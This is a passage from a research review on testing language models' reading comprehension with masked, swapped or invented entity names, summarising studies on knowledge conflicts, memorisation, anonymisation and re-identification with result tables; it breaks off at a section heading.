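Entity markers hide who a text is about, but they make it read unnaturally. A test designer can keep the text natural by swapping each name for another real one, swapping it for a made-up one, or writing the whole passage about invented people and events. The table shows what each method does to a sentence about the physicist Marie Curie.

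| Method | Result | What a model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marie Curie left Warsaw for Paris in 1891 and later discovered radium. | Everything it knows about Curie |
| Entity markers | ent4 left ent9 for ent2 in 1891 and later discovered radium. | The date and the discovery |
| Other real names | Florence Nightingale left Madrid for Oslo in 1891 and later discovered radium. | The date and the discovery, plus facts about Nightingale that contradict the sentence |
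| Made-up names | Mirela Dostin left Varsk for Pellonne in 1891 and later discovered radium. | The date and the discovery, plus hints in the names, such as that Mirela is a woman |
| Invented passage | Mirela Dostin left Varsk for Pellonne in the spring and later exposed a fraud at the harbour. | Hints in the names, and a general idea of how such stories go |

Because the other methods change only names, the word "radium" gives Curie away in every version except the invented passage.

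Unlike markers, other real names can show whether a model answered from memory or from the passage. Suppose the question is "X discovered radium". If a marker replaces Marie Curie's name, a model that recognises her and a model that only reads the passage both answer "ent4". If Florence Nightingale's name replaces it, a model that relies on memory will probably answer "Marie Curie", while one that relies on the text will answer "Florence Nightingale".

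### Passages that contradict what a model has learned

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, turned this difference into a test. They define a knowledge conflict as a clash between the passage and a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training. They took questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number and replaced that answer throughout the passage, without changing the question. In their example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The edited passage reports a declaration of war on Taiwan, but the model still answers "Germany".

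They chose the substitutes in four ways and checked samples by hand. One of their passages is about Saint Peter, who guards the gates of heaven:

| Substitute | Example | Still grammatical | People find the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| An answer of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
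| An entity of the same type and a chosen popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| An answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

Their main model was T5, which writes its answer word by word and can therefore give one that isn't in the passage. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. If p₁ is the share of these on which it still gives the original answer, and p₂ the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

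p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages, gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time when another answer from the same dataset had replaced it in the passage. Models trained on NewsQA did so up to 75 percent of the time. Many other answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. One edited passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco". The model, which had answered "the crazy chicken" before the edit, then answered "the oiled bird".

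The models seem to have learned most of what they remembered from the benchmark itself. A model trained on Natural Questions had a memorisation ratio of 29.5 percent on its own training questions, 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, and 1.5 percent on new questions with new answers. Larger models relied on memory more. On answers that had occurred in training, the ratio rose from below 15 percent for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion. It also rose on new answers for the largest models.

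Reading models that copy their answer from the passage, as those built for the CNN dataset did, can't answer with a memorised name instead. Longpre and colleagues found a memorisation ratio near zero for such a model, but it still wrongly answered at least 15 percent of the questions it had answered correctly before the swap.

Adding edited passages to the training data made T5 rely more on the text. The ratio on its training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent, and its accuracy on unedited *NewsQA* questions, which it had not trained on, rose from 21.4 to 25.8 percent. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides a dataset of such passages for this kind of training. Entity substitution also spread quickly as a test, and the survey *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls it the most popular way to examine conflicts between a passage and a model's knowledge.

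Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, object to using these conflicts to measure comprehension. A model that answers "Germany" may have understood the sentence about Taiwan and rejected it as false. To separate misunderstanding from disbelief, they wrote 50 simple facts in three versions. In one set, Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights in the true version and for immigrants' rights in the contradicting one. In the imaginary version, "the Zogloxians" fought for women's rights.

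GPT-3.5 had an F1 score below 70 when the text contradicted what it had learned in training, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. All the models scored nearly perfectly on the imaginary version, so they could read the sentences. The passages were very easy, though, usually a single sentence that stated the answer. The models made many more mistakes with hypothetical statements. A text that says only "If Zorg were a stew" doesn't establish what Zorg is, but models often answered "a stew" instead of declining to answer.

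Newer models seem readier to follow the text. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave two models sets of facts in which the answer was sometimes wrong. On questions that each model could answer from memory, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the true answer for only 8.2 percent of the wrong contexts and Llama-3.1-8B for 12.0 percent. Llama gave a wrong answer for about 20 percent and declined to answer most of the rest. Pham Van and Tran counted only the true answer as correct because their aim is a system that tells users the truth, but in a reading test, repeating the answer in the wrong context would be correct.

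### The same question under a new name

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, changed the answer's name in the passage, the question and the answer key alike. They tested readers that copy their answer from the passage, so an old name could not reappear as the answer. The new names came from other answers in the same test set, from databases of real people and places, or from a generator of random strings such as "Uqlcs". BERT, trained on the unchanged text, gave these percentages of exactly correct answers:

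| New name | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kept | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From the same test set | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From a database | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random string | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

In the first three datasets, people marked the answers in the passages. SearchQA and TriviaQA instead pair each question with web text that contains the answer, whether or not the text supports it. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such pairs can't learn to find the answer by reading and learns about the names instead. For example, it might choose the thriller writer Jack Higgins whenever his name appears and the question asks for an author.

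Replacing names with others from the same test set gives the cleanest estimate of how much the original names contributed. The text keeps almost the same length and style, so the drop in score should mostly reflect lost knowledge about the original entity. That drop was 2.5 points on SQuAD and 14.4 on TriviaQA. When Welbl and colleagues replaced names with markers, the markers also made the task simpler, which hid part of the loss.

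Replacing names with random strings lowered BERT's score on TriviaQA by 48 points, 33.6 more than an ordinary swap did. That extra drop reflects how unusual the new names are rather than what BERT had learned about the old ones. Replacing place names with others from a database lowered the score by 36.3 points, compared with 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations, perhaps because the training data contained far fewer different places.

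The origin of a person's name also affected scores. On TriviaQA questions about people, BERT scored 54.6 percent with American names and 44.8 percent with Chinese ones. SpanBERT, which was pretrained to fill in whole missing phrases, had a smaller gap, scoring 69.1 and 65.2 percent. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced entity names in SQuAD with names from Africa. They found that people's names were especially difficult and that larger models handled new names better, whereas Yan and colleagues had found that places were hardest and that model size helped little.

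Current models are still sensitive to names. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether language models recognise mock politeness in dialogue. The researchers renamed every character in 508 questions but left their ranks, relationships and lines unchanged. Accuracy fell by between 3.5 and 9.7 points for four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, which lost the most. A model the researchers had trained for the task kept its score. The drops could come from memories of the original characters or from associations with the names themselves.

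### Finding a name that fits

A replacement of the right type can still make a sentence nonsensical. One passage edited by Longpre and colleagues refers to "1000 sq metres farmers", because both the old and new answers counted as numbers. Yan and colleagues reduced such clashes by drawing first names from separate male, female and neutral lists. They checked 30 substitutions for each kind of entity and found between 26 and 29 of each 30 valid.

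Choosing a replacement from a similar sentence works only slightly better than choosing one at random. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) tested both methods on text in 35 languages, using real replacements of the same type and language as the original. Of the random choices, 97 of 140 passed review, compared with 107 of 140 from similar sentences.

Names also depend on each other. If Saudi Arabia becomes Norway, Riyadh has to become Oslo, or the passage will contain a new error. *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (2026) uses replacement tables to hide private details from an outside language model. The tables must be consistent for such pairs, and for forms of a name like "John" and "John Jordan". A language model produced good enough tables only after its instructions had been refined repeatedly.

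Made-up names avoid false statements about real people, but they work only if the model has never encountered them. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, for samples of real and invented names. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. But most developers don't publish their training text. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names from the letter patterns of real ones and removes those that match known entities, but states that the remaining names may still appear in a model's training data.

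*∞Bench* (2024), a set of tests on very long texts, replaces the main characters' names in published novels to make what it calls "fake novels". The events stay the same, so a model that knows the book could still recognise it.

### News that never happened

In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoided familiar plots by inventing events as well as names. They had GPT-4o write 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, then 1,800 news articles about those events. They checked the names against Wikipedia to exclude well-known entities. To keep the model from retelling real news under other names, they had it propose several incompatible continuations after each event and picked one at random.

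In one timeline, the blogger Selvia Renek questions whether the company Amber Glaze Delights is open about its suppliers. One question asks what the writer of the piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about a certification programme. Answering it requires two articles, one that names Renek as the writer and another that describes her doubts about whether the programme was robust enough. A model chooses from seven options, one of which is that the question can't be answered.

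Declining to answer is the correct option when the researchers withhold a necessary article or add a false or unverifiable detail to the question. They tested seven small models from the Phi and Qwen families. The best overall, Qwen2.5-32B, correctly answered 79.4 percent of the answerable questions that link two facts. It correctly declined only 41.7 percent of the time when such a question lacked evidence, and 26.7 percent of the time when it contained an unverifiable detail.

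The models did worst when they had the article with the answer but not the one identifying the person. In that case, 70 to 91 percent of their errors were answers given as if they had all the evidence. With real people, a model might have known who wrote the piece, which would have made its answer reasonable, but it could only guess about Renek, who doesn't exist.

GPT-4 Turbo could answer some questions about invented people without the articles. Glockner and colleagues gave it 250 questions with four options each and no articles. It correctly answered 53.6 percent of the questions that link two facts, but 24.4 percent of those about lengths of time, which is no better than chance. The researchers found no obvious giveaways and suspect that the model could favour wording that a related model had produced. A model can therefore still use word statistics to find an answer, especially when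 the answer is a phrase like "robust enough" instead of a name.

Text written by a language model may also be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one on negation and one on quantities. The results were often valid and cost far less than the originals, but they were easier for language models than the questions people had written. The filter for *NeoQA* may add to this problem. It removed the 42.5 percent of questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer from the facts they were based on, which eliminated faulty questions and probably some hard ones too. When people checked 350 of the remaining items, the majority agreed with the expected answer on 94 percent of them.

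### One set of facts under two sets of names

A benchmark with only invented names can't show how much real ones would have helped. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) therefore made two versions of the same collection of more than 6,000 documents, one with real names and one with invented names. They took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and for the invented version they renamed the entities and moved every date by 39 years. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, for example, and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale.

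GPT-5-mini wrote the invented version first. If it had started with Austria, it might have added facts about Vienna from memory, but it had no such facts to add about an invented country. The program then put the real names back to create the second version. The whole process cost $372.

Some clues are hard to remove. If Tokyo were renamed "Torioka", the new name would still suggest Japan. The word "einsteinium" is lowercase, so the renaming rule would skip it, and a page connecting the element to a renamed scientist would reveal Einstein. Gu and colleagues removed such pages, along with any whose subject GPT-5-mini could identify.

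One question asks who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. In the other version, Reynolds is Derek Veylan and the answer changes from George Vancouver to Altheon Metronis. The researchers asked 1,200 such pairs of questions and scored the answers with F1:

| Model | What it received | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
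| GPT-5-mini | Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Results of repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | All necessary documents | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All necessary documents | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | All necessary documents | 66.4 | 76.7 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | All necessary documents | 73.6 | 82.8 | −9.2 |

When given the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, all four models did better with invented names than with real ones, some only slightly. This condition is the closest to a CNN question. Gu and colleagues think that memories of the real entities distracted the models from the text. Scoring may also play a part, since a model might answer with another name for a real place that isn't in the answer key. As in the experiments with markers, memory could still have helped on some questions, even though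 the models did worse with real names overall.

The advantage of real names appears when the model has to find the documents. One search retrieved 56 percent of the necessary documents in the real version and 45 percent in the invented one. When documents were missing, a model could supply the missing information from memory only if the names were real. Real names also helped models follow links from one page to another. When it could see only the links, GPT-5-mini reached the target 50.8 percent of the time with real names and 19.8 percent with invented ones. Showing it the text of each page narrowed the gap from 31 percentage points to about 22.

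Later projects use invented worlds for other purposes. *StressEval* (2026) takes questions that a model got wrong and builds new ones that are difficult in the same way. When the difficulty lies in the reasoning, it rewrites the source with fictitious entities to keep the model from answering from memory. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses fictional communities to train search agents, language models that look things up over many steps. An agent may have to follow a chain of up to seven relationships, for example to find the sister of the friend of someone's parent. Fixed templates produce the articles, so a program can check every answer, but the text is much simpler than news.

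### Facts too recent for the model to know

A benchmark can also keep real names and events but ask about something that happened after the model's training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) does this for search agents. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact that became public in the 90 days before the benchmark was made. It uses obscure events, such as newly disclosed software flaws and minor sports results, because models may learn about major news quickly through later updates.

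The researchers wanted an alternative to BrowseComp, an established test with answers that are hard to find on the web. When they took away the search tools, one model answered 44.5 percent of a set of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they restored search but removed all the supporting documents, it got only 8.0 percent. The agents appeared to use search mainly to confirm answers they had already guessed, and they did poorly when they found no confirmation.

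Without search, every model answered less than 2 percent of the new questions correctly. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 72.1 to 43.2 percent. People solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31 percent of the new ones, so the new questions do not seem harder in themselves. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop. Its BrowseComp score was the lowest, but it scored higher than five other models on the new test.

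Questions about recent news need no swapped names or invented text, but the news gets old. To measure the effect of this ageing, Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes dated June 2022 to September 2024, without any articles. It did better on the older quizzes, and its accuracy fell sharply for those from around March 2023, several months before its reported training data ended. Even on later news it scored above chance, probably because common sense rules out some of the options. New quizzes can replace the old ones, but then a change in scores may come from the questions instead of the models.

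## Large language models on anonymised text

Unlike the neural readers of 2015, a large language model is trained on much of the public web, probably including many of the CNN articles with the original names. It may therefore be able to identify the people in an article even when codes replace their names.

### Guessing a name the passage does not contain

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, used cloze questions to test memory instead of reading. They wanted to find out which novels OpenAI's models had memorised, since the company doesn't publish its training data. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of fiction, choosing passages that contained one person's name and no other names. They removed the name and asked the models to supply it. In one passage, someone and his family go to the farm with seed-yams, hoes and machetes. The answer is Okonkwo,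 from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*.

A CNN article contains the answer to its question, but these passages don't. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got every question wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would be right 0.6 percent of the time. The models did far better on some books:

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
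| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |

The models scored much lower on most books. GPT-4 averaged 24.4 percent on novels from before 1923 and 23.5 percent on science fiction and fantasy, but only 1.7 percent on a collection of novels by Black authors. It tended to score higher on books quoted on more web pages. The correlation with Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones.

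A model may score highly without having memorised the passages word for word. Most passages of *Alice* with only one name in them probably name Alice, so a model that recognises the book can guess the heroine. Recognition alone is a problem for an anonymised reading test, because the model can then use everything else it has learned about the story.

How much memorising a book helps GPT-4 depends on the question. Chang and colleagues gave it a 250-word passage from each novel and asked when the book was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it had memorised best and 14.5 years for the tenth it had memorised least. They then asked how much time passes within the passage, which a reader has to work out from the text. GPT-4's estimates correlated somewhat better with human ones for the best-memorised tenth than for the least-memorised (0.50 against 0.27),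 but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths instead.

A CNN question falls between these two tasks. A model is supposed to answer it from the article, but the question also states a fact about a real event, which the model may have learned from other reports.

### Recognising a company or person from the details

Finance researchers have studied recognition closely because it can invalidate their tests of whether a language model can predict share prices from the news. If the news is old and the model recognises the company, its prediction may draw on training data about what later happened to the shares. Many researchers therefore remove the company's name.

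Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested anonymisation on transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its latest results. They replaced names, numbers, places and dates with codes. One anonymised excerpt was mostly general talk about production bottlenecks, design centers, a retail division and a large order that the customer had asked the company to hold back, but GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised more than 85 percent of the calls by each of seven large technology companies, including every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. These companies are among the most written about, so the rate for an ordinary company is probably lower.

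In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of companies. They prepared 400 summaries of recent news about members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, leaving out company names, people's names, dates and share-price movements. The model had to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. Guessing based only on how much news each company usually gets would be right 28 percent of the time. The commercial models were right 62 to 74 percent of the time, and a model with openly available weights was right 32 percent of the time. Dehkordi and colleagues conclude that masking names does not hide which company a text is about.

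Recognising a company did not clearly help the models predict its share price. When Dehkordi and colleagues put the names back, forecasts did not improve for the model that most often recognised companies. The open model recognised almost no companies, yet its forecasts succeeded and failed in the same places as those of the commercial models. Similarly, in a reading test, a model may recognise the subject of an article and still take its answer from the text.

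Language models can also recognise people in anonymised text, including some who are not famous. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. They had a language model use those pages to write an interview with each person about their work, then removed names and other direct identifiers. Three open-weight models identified between 15 and 28 percent of the people from memory alone. With web search, the best models identified about 48 percent.

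Wen and Li then masked the remaining named entities with standard software. They used 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person, and tested 12 model set-ups, nearly all with web search. Mean accuracy fell only from 75.1 to 62.0 percent. The software changed just 0.42 percent of the characters and missed most of the clues, which were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and the number of years it took. Replacing such details with false ones lowered accuracy to 34.2 percent. Even then, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

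These people all have a public presence on the web, and the interviews came from pages that a model might have learned or could find. The rates therefore don't apply to people in general. But most of the people in a CNN article have a public presence too, and journalists add the kind of detail that revealed who Wen and Li's subjects were.

Removing dates doesn't hide the period either. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a check in which a language model received undated summaries of the American economy for each of 147 months, with prices, policy settings and headlines. The model named the exact month in 81 percent of its answers.

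Masking works better when little distinctive detail remains. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) introduced a stock-trading benchmark that replaces ticker symbols and dates. Ten attempts to undo the masking succeeded in at most 1.5 percent of cases, where success meant identifying both the company and the date. The remaining clues, such as a company's sector and how much its share price varies, probably fit many companies and periods.

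A news article resembles an earnings call much more than a table of prices, so a current model would probably recognise the subjects of many anonymised CNN articles. None of these studies used the CNN questions, so they can't show how many.

### What happens to scores when codes replace names

Companies also replace names with codes to protect privacy before sending documents to a language model. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how this affects accuracy. They ran five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, once with the original text and once with codes that show an entity's type, such as LOC-1 for London and LOC-2 for Berlin. Before scoring, their program turned any codes in the models' answers back into names.

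These are the scores on five of the benchmarks, with the original text first and the coded text second:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Teuken-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (questions on retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.31 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic exam questions) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
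| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

RGB and MuSR questions average 79 and 67 mentions of names, respectively, but replacing the names with codes sharply lowered scores on RGB and hardly affected those on MuSR. One likely reason is that MuSR's stories, which include murder mysteries, are about invented characters, so the codes hide little useful information. The stories also have about nine different entities each, against 35 in an RGB question, so a model has far fewer codes to keep track of.

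The fall on RGB is harder to explain, because its questions come with documents that contain the answers. A model should be able to match the coded question to the coded documents, as the reading models of 2015 did on CNN. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the task depends on precise information about entities. The coding itself may also have lowered the scores. Their software misses up to 9 percent of entities, and if it codes a name in the documents but misses it in the question, the two no longer match. A model might also return a code in a slightly different form, which the program could not turn back into a name.

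Other items show how the scoring can distort the comparison. In a question about a Mars rover, the model chose option D both times, but it got no credit when it repeated the option's text and full credit when it gave only the letter. In a medical question, the software coded three of the four answer options and left one readable. The model picked the readable one and got full credit, although the answer key for the original question gives a different option. Because the codes can affect scores like this, a fall in score doesn't by itself show that the names had been helping.

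Deußer and colleagues also conclude that more capable models lose the most points, because they rely more on prior knowledge of the names. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points and Teuken-7B, the weakest model, lost 2.3. But more than half of Qwen's loss comes from RGB. Without RGB, its average loss is about 3.2 points and Teuken's about 0.3. Teuken also scored zero or almost zero on two benchmarks even with the original text, so its scores there could hardly fall.

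Deußer and colleagues write that all five models did as well or better on TruthfulQA when codes replaced names, but their table shows GPT-4o mini falling from 0.61 to 0.60. The other four gained between 1 and 8 points. The researchers suggest that removing names might stop a model from recalling false claims it has learned about them. In the TruthfulQA item they print, however, the model did worse with a code. It correctly named the United Kingdom when asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, but answered with an invented placeholder when a code replaced "Europe".

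### Questions that don't survive the codes

Many of the eleven benchmarks test knowledge and provide no passage. Removing names from such a question can take away what it is about. In a school science question about when a solar eclipse occurs, the right answer is that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. In the coded version, the Moon blocks "LOC-1" from "LOC-2". The model answered the original correctly, but in the coded version it chose the option in which LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2.

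Deußer and colleagues use this item to show that removing key entities can make the right answer impossible to identify. A person could still find it, because the Moon comes between the other two bodies whichever code stands for the Sun. But the question was meant to test whether pupils know how the Earth, Moon and Sun line up, and with the codes they must also work out which code stands for which body.

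Another item really is impossible to answer after anonymisation. The original text says the euro traded at $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and the model has to say what happened to the euro. Codes replace both amounts, so no one can tell which is higher. The model answered that the euro had fallen.

A reading test is less vulnerable to this problem because the passage can supply what the codes hide, but the codes still have to keep different entities apart. Deußer and colleagues compared several ways of hiding names on MuSR, using GPT-4o mini. With numbered codes, the model scored 0.70, close to the 0.73 that they report for the original text in this experiment. When general labels replaced the names, so that every place became "city", it scored 0.58. When every name became "redacted", it scored 0.52.

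A story is hard to follow when all the suspects have the same name, and Liu and colleagues had seen one model fail on CNN for the same reason. Part of the loss on MuSR may again come from scoring, because a program can't determine which name to restore when the model answers "redacted". Telling the model that its text had been anonymised made no consistent difference.

All five models date from 2024, so current models may not show losses of the same size. A newer model might well answer the eclipse item correctly, but no model could answer the question about the euro.

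### The same sentence about a different company

A name can also change how a model interprets a statement it already understands. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that will lay off 10,000 employees. This is probably more bad news if the company is a struggling retailer, but it may be a sign of careful cost control if the company is a profitable technology firm. When codes replace the company's name and the number, the two announcements become identical.

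To measure the effect of anonymisation, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read transcripts of company conference calls and estimate how likely the company's credit rating was to be downgraded. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Its estimates were more accurate with the original transcripts than with anonymised ones, and the estimates from the anonymised transcripts added no significant information to those from the originals.

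They then asked the model to rate ten kinds of credit risk and quote a passage in support of each rating. About 41 percent of the lost accuracy came from cases where the codes had removed the evidence or led the model to quote a different passage. The rest came from cases where the model quoted the same passage but rated the risk differently.

The codes also hid numbers, which mattered about as much as the names of companies and people, so names account for only part of the loss. The model could not remember these particular downgrades, but it could still use what it had learned earlier about the companies, which may partly explain why the original transcripts produced better forecasts. A CNN-style test deliberately excludes such knowledge, so a lower score there would be expected and would not be evidence against the markers.

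### Running the analysis twice

Replacing names with codes can also show how much a model relies on memory when it is supposed to be analysing data. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave tables of measurements for 100 genes to the language model Claude and asked it to rank the 20 most promising targets for cancer drugs, using only the data. He did this twice for each of four cancers, once with the genes' names and once with codes such as Gene_088.

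For colorectal cancer, the model ranked the gene KRAS first under its name and fifth under a code. With the name shown, the model's explanation cited existing drugs that act on KRAS, information that was not in the table. On average, 16 percent of the top 20 changed when codes replaced the names, though both versions contained the same targets of approved drugs. In a similar test with S&P 500 companies, about a third of the top 20 changed. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation, since a language model may give a different ranking each time it runs.

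The comparison could also understate the influence of memory. Cuccarese warns that other columns can reveal which gene a code stands for. For example, a mutation rate of 42 percent in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS. The coded table gave Gene_088 a rate of 42.1 percent, so the model may have recognised it as KRAS.

### Models trained without names

Replacing names with codes when a model is already in use can't remove what it learned during training. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, therefore replaced the names in the training text itself. This makes their training similar to that of the 2015 reading models, which also learned from anonymised text. Their smallest training set, of 2.5 billion tokens, includes the CNN and Daily Mail articles and a much larger amount of Wikipedia text.

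For each design, Cohen and colleagues trained one model on the original text and another on text with codes such as PERSON74. A code stands for the same name throughout one document and for other names elsewhere. Dates and numbers stay. The software missed 10 to 13 percent of the names, and it gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different codes because it did not resolve coreference. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on each benchmark's own training questions, meaning that they trained them a little further on examples of the task. These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion weights:

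| Test | Trained with names | Trained with codes |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no passage | 34.7% | 3.9% |
| SQuAD, no passage | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| LAMA, with passage | 43.2% | 48.5% |
| SQuAD, with passage | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.6% | 39.6% |

LAMA is a set of factual sentences, each with a word missing, such as the place where a person was born. Cohen and colleagues conclude that training without names almost completely suppresses a model's memory for facts but often improves the model's use of a passage.

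The collapse in memory is partly built into the test, because its questions are coded too. The model trained with names might be asked where Barack Obama was born, and the other model where PERSON74 was born. No model could answer the second question, whatever it had learned. Even if it guessed the right place, it would have no code for it, because the answer doesn't appear in the question. Any model should therefore score near zero.

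Asking the model about Barack Obama by name would test whether it had really learned fewer facts. Cohen and colleagues did test it with real names, and their table lists an average of 2.9 percent without a passage. This is exactly the same average as with codes, and they discuss only the model's other scores in this test, so it isn't clear that they measured it separately. If they did, it would be strong evidence that the facts are missing.

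They also took a model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on coded text. Its average score on LAMA and SQuAD without a passage fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 percent, so later training on codes evidently erases little of what a model has already learned. They seem to have tested this model on questions with real names, since it could hardly have answered so many coded ones. If so, the gap between 28.5 and 2.9 percent reflects differences in both the training and the questions.

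Fine-tuning also complicates the comparison, because some of the 34.7 percent on LAMA may come from the benchmark's own training questions, which Longpre and colleagues had found to be a major source of remembered answers.

The format may also explain the gains when the model is given a passage. Each code is a single token, which may make answers easier to produce, as markers did for some networks on WikiHop. This could account for a gain of 3.9 points on SQuAD even if the model were no better at reading.

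But it can't account for the five-point gain on CommonsenseQA, where many questions contain no names. For example, when asked how you show that you agree with someone, the model trained with names answered "handshake" and the model trained with codes answered "nodding". Training without names seems to have helped in some other way. A small model has limited room to store information, so leaving out facts about people may free some of it for general patterns of language. Replacing random words at the same rate as names gave much smaller gains, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making the training text harder to predict.

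The model trained with codes also refused more often to answer when the evidence was poor. With 10 billion tokens of training text and passages from a search of Wikipedia, it declined to answer 19 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, compared with 11 percent for the model trained with names. It was also more accurate, at 44.9 percent compared with 35.7 percent. In an example from another benchmark, the models had to judge the claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, which nothing in Wikipedia supported or refuted. The model trained with names judged the claim false, while the model trained with codes correctly answered that it didn't have enough information. It saw only PERSON467 in place of Swift's name, so nothing it might have learned about her could have influenced its answer.

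Cohen and colleagues also checked whether the model could read ordinary text after training on text with coded names. With the names restored, its score on a fact-checking benchmark fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and its scores on three common-sense tests changed by less than two points. These figures are hard to compare with the main results because some differ from the corresponding scores by about 20 points, without explanation.

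The largest of these models has about three billion weights, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, whereas developers now train language models on trillions. In that much text, descriptions such as "the 44th President" would appear far more often next to facts about the same person, so a model could learn a lot about Barack Obama without ever seeing his name.

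## Does reading without background knowledge count as comprehension?

Hermann and colleagues treated answering questions from the passage alone as evidence of comprehension, which assumes that a reader can comprehend a text without outside knowledge. According to an influential theory in psychology, however, people understand a text by connecting it to what they already know. If so, a test that shuts out prior knowledge measures something narrower than comprehension.

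### Text base and situation model

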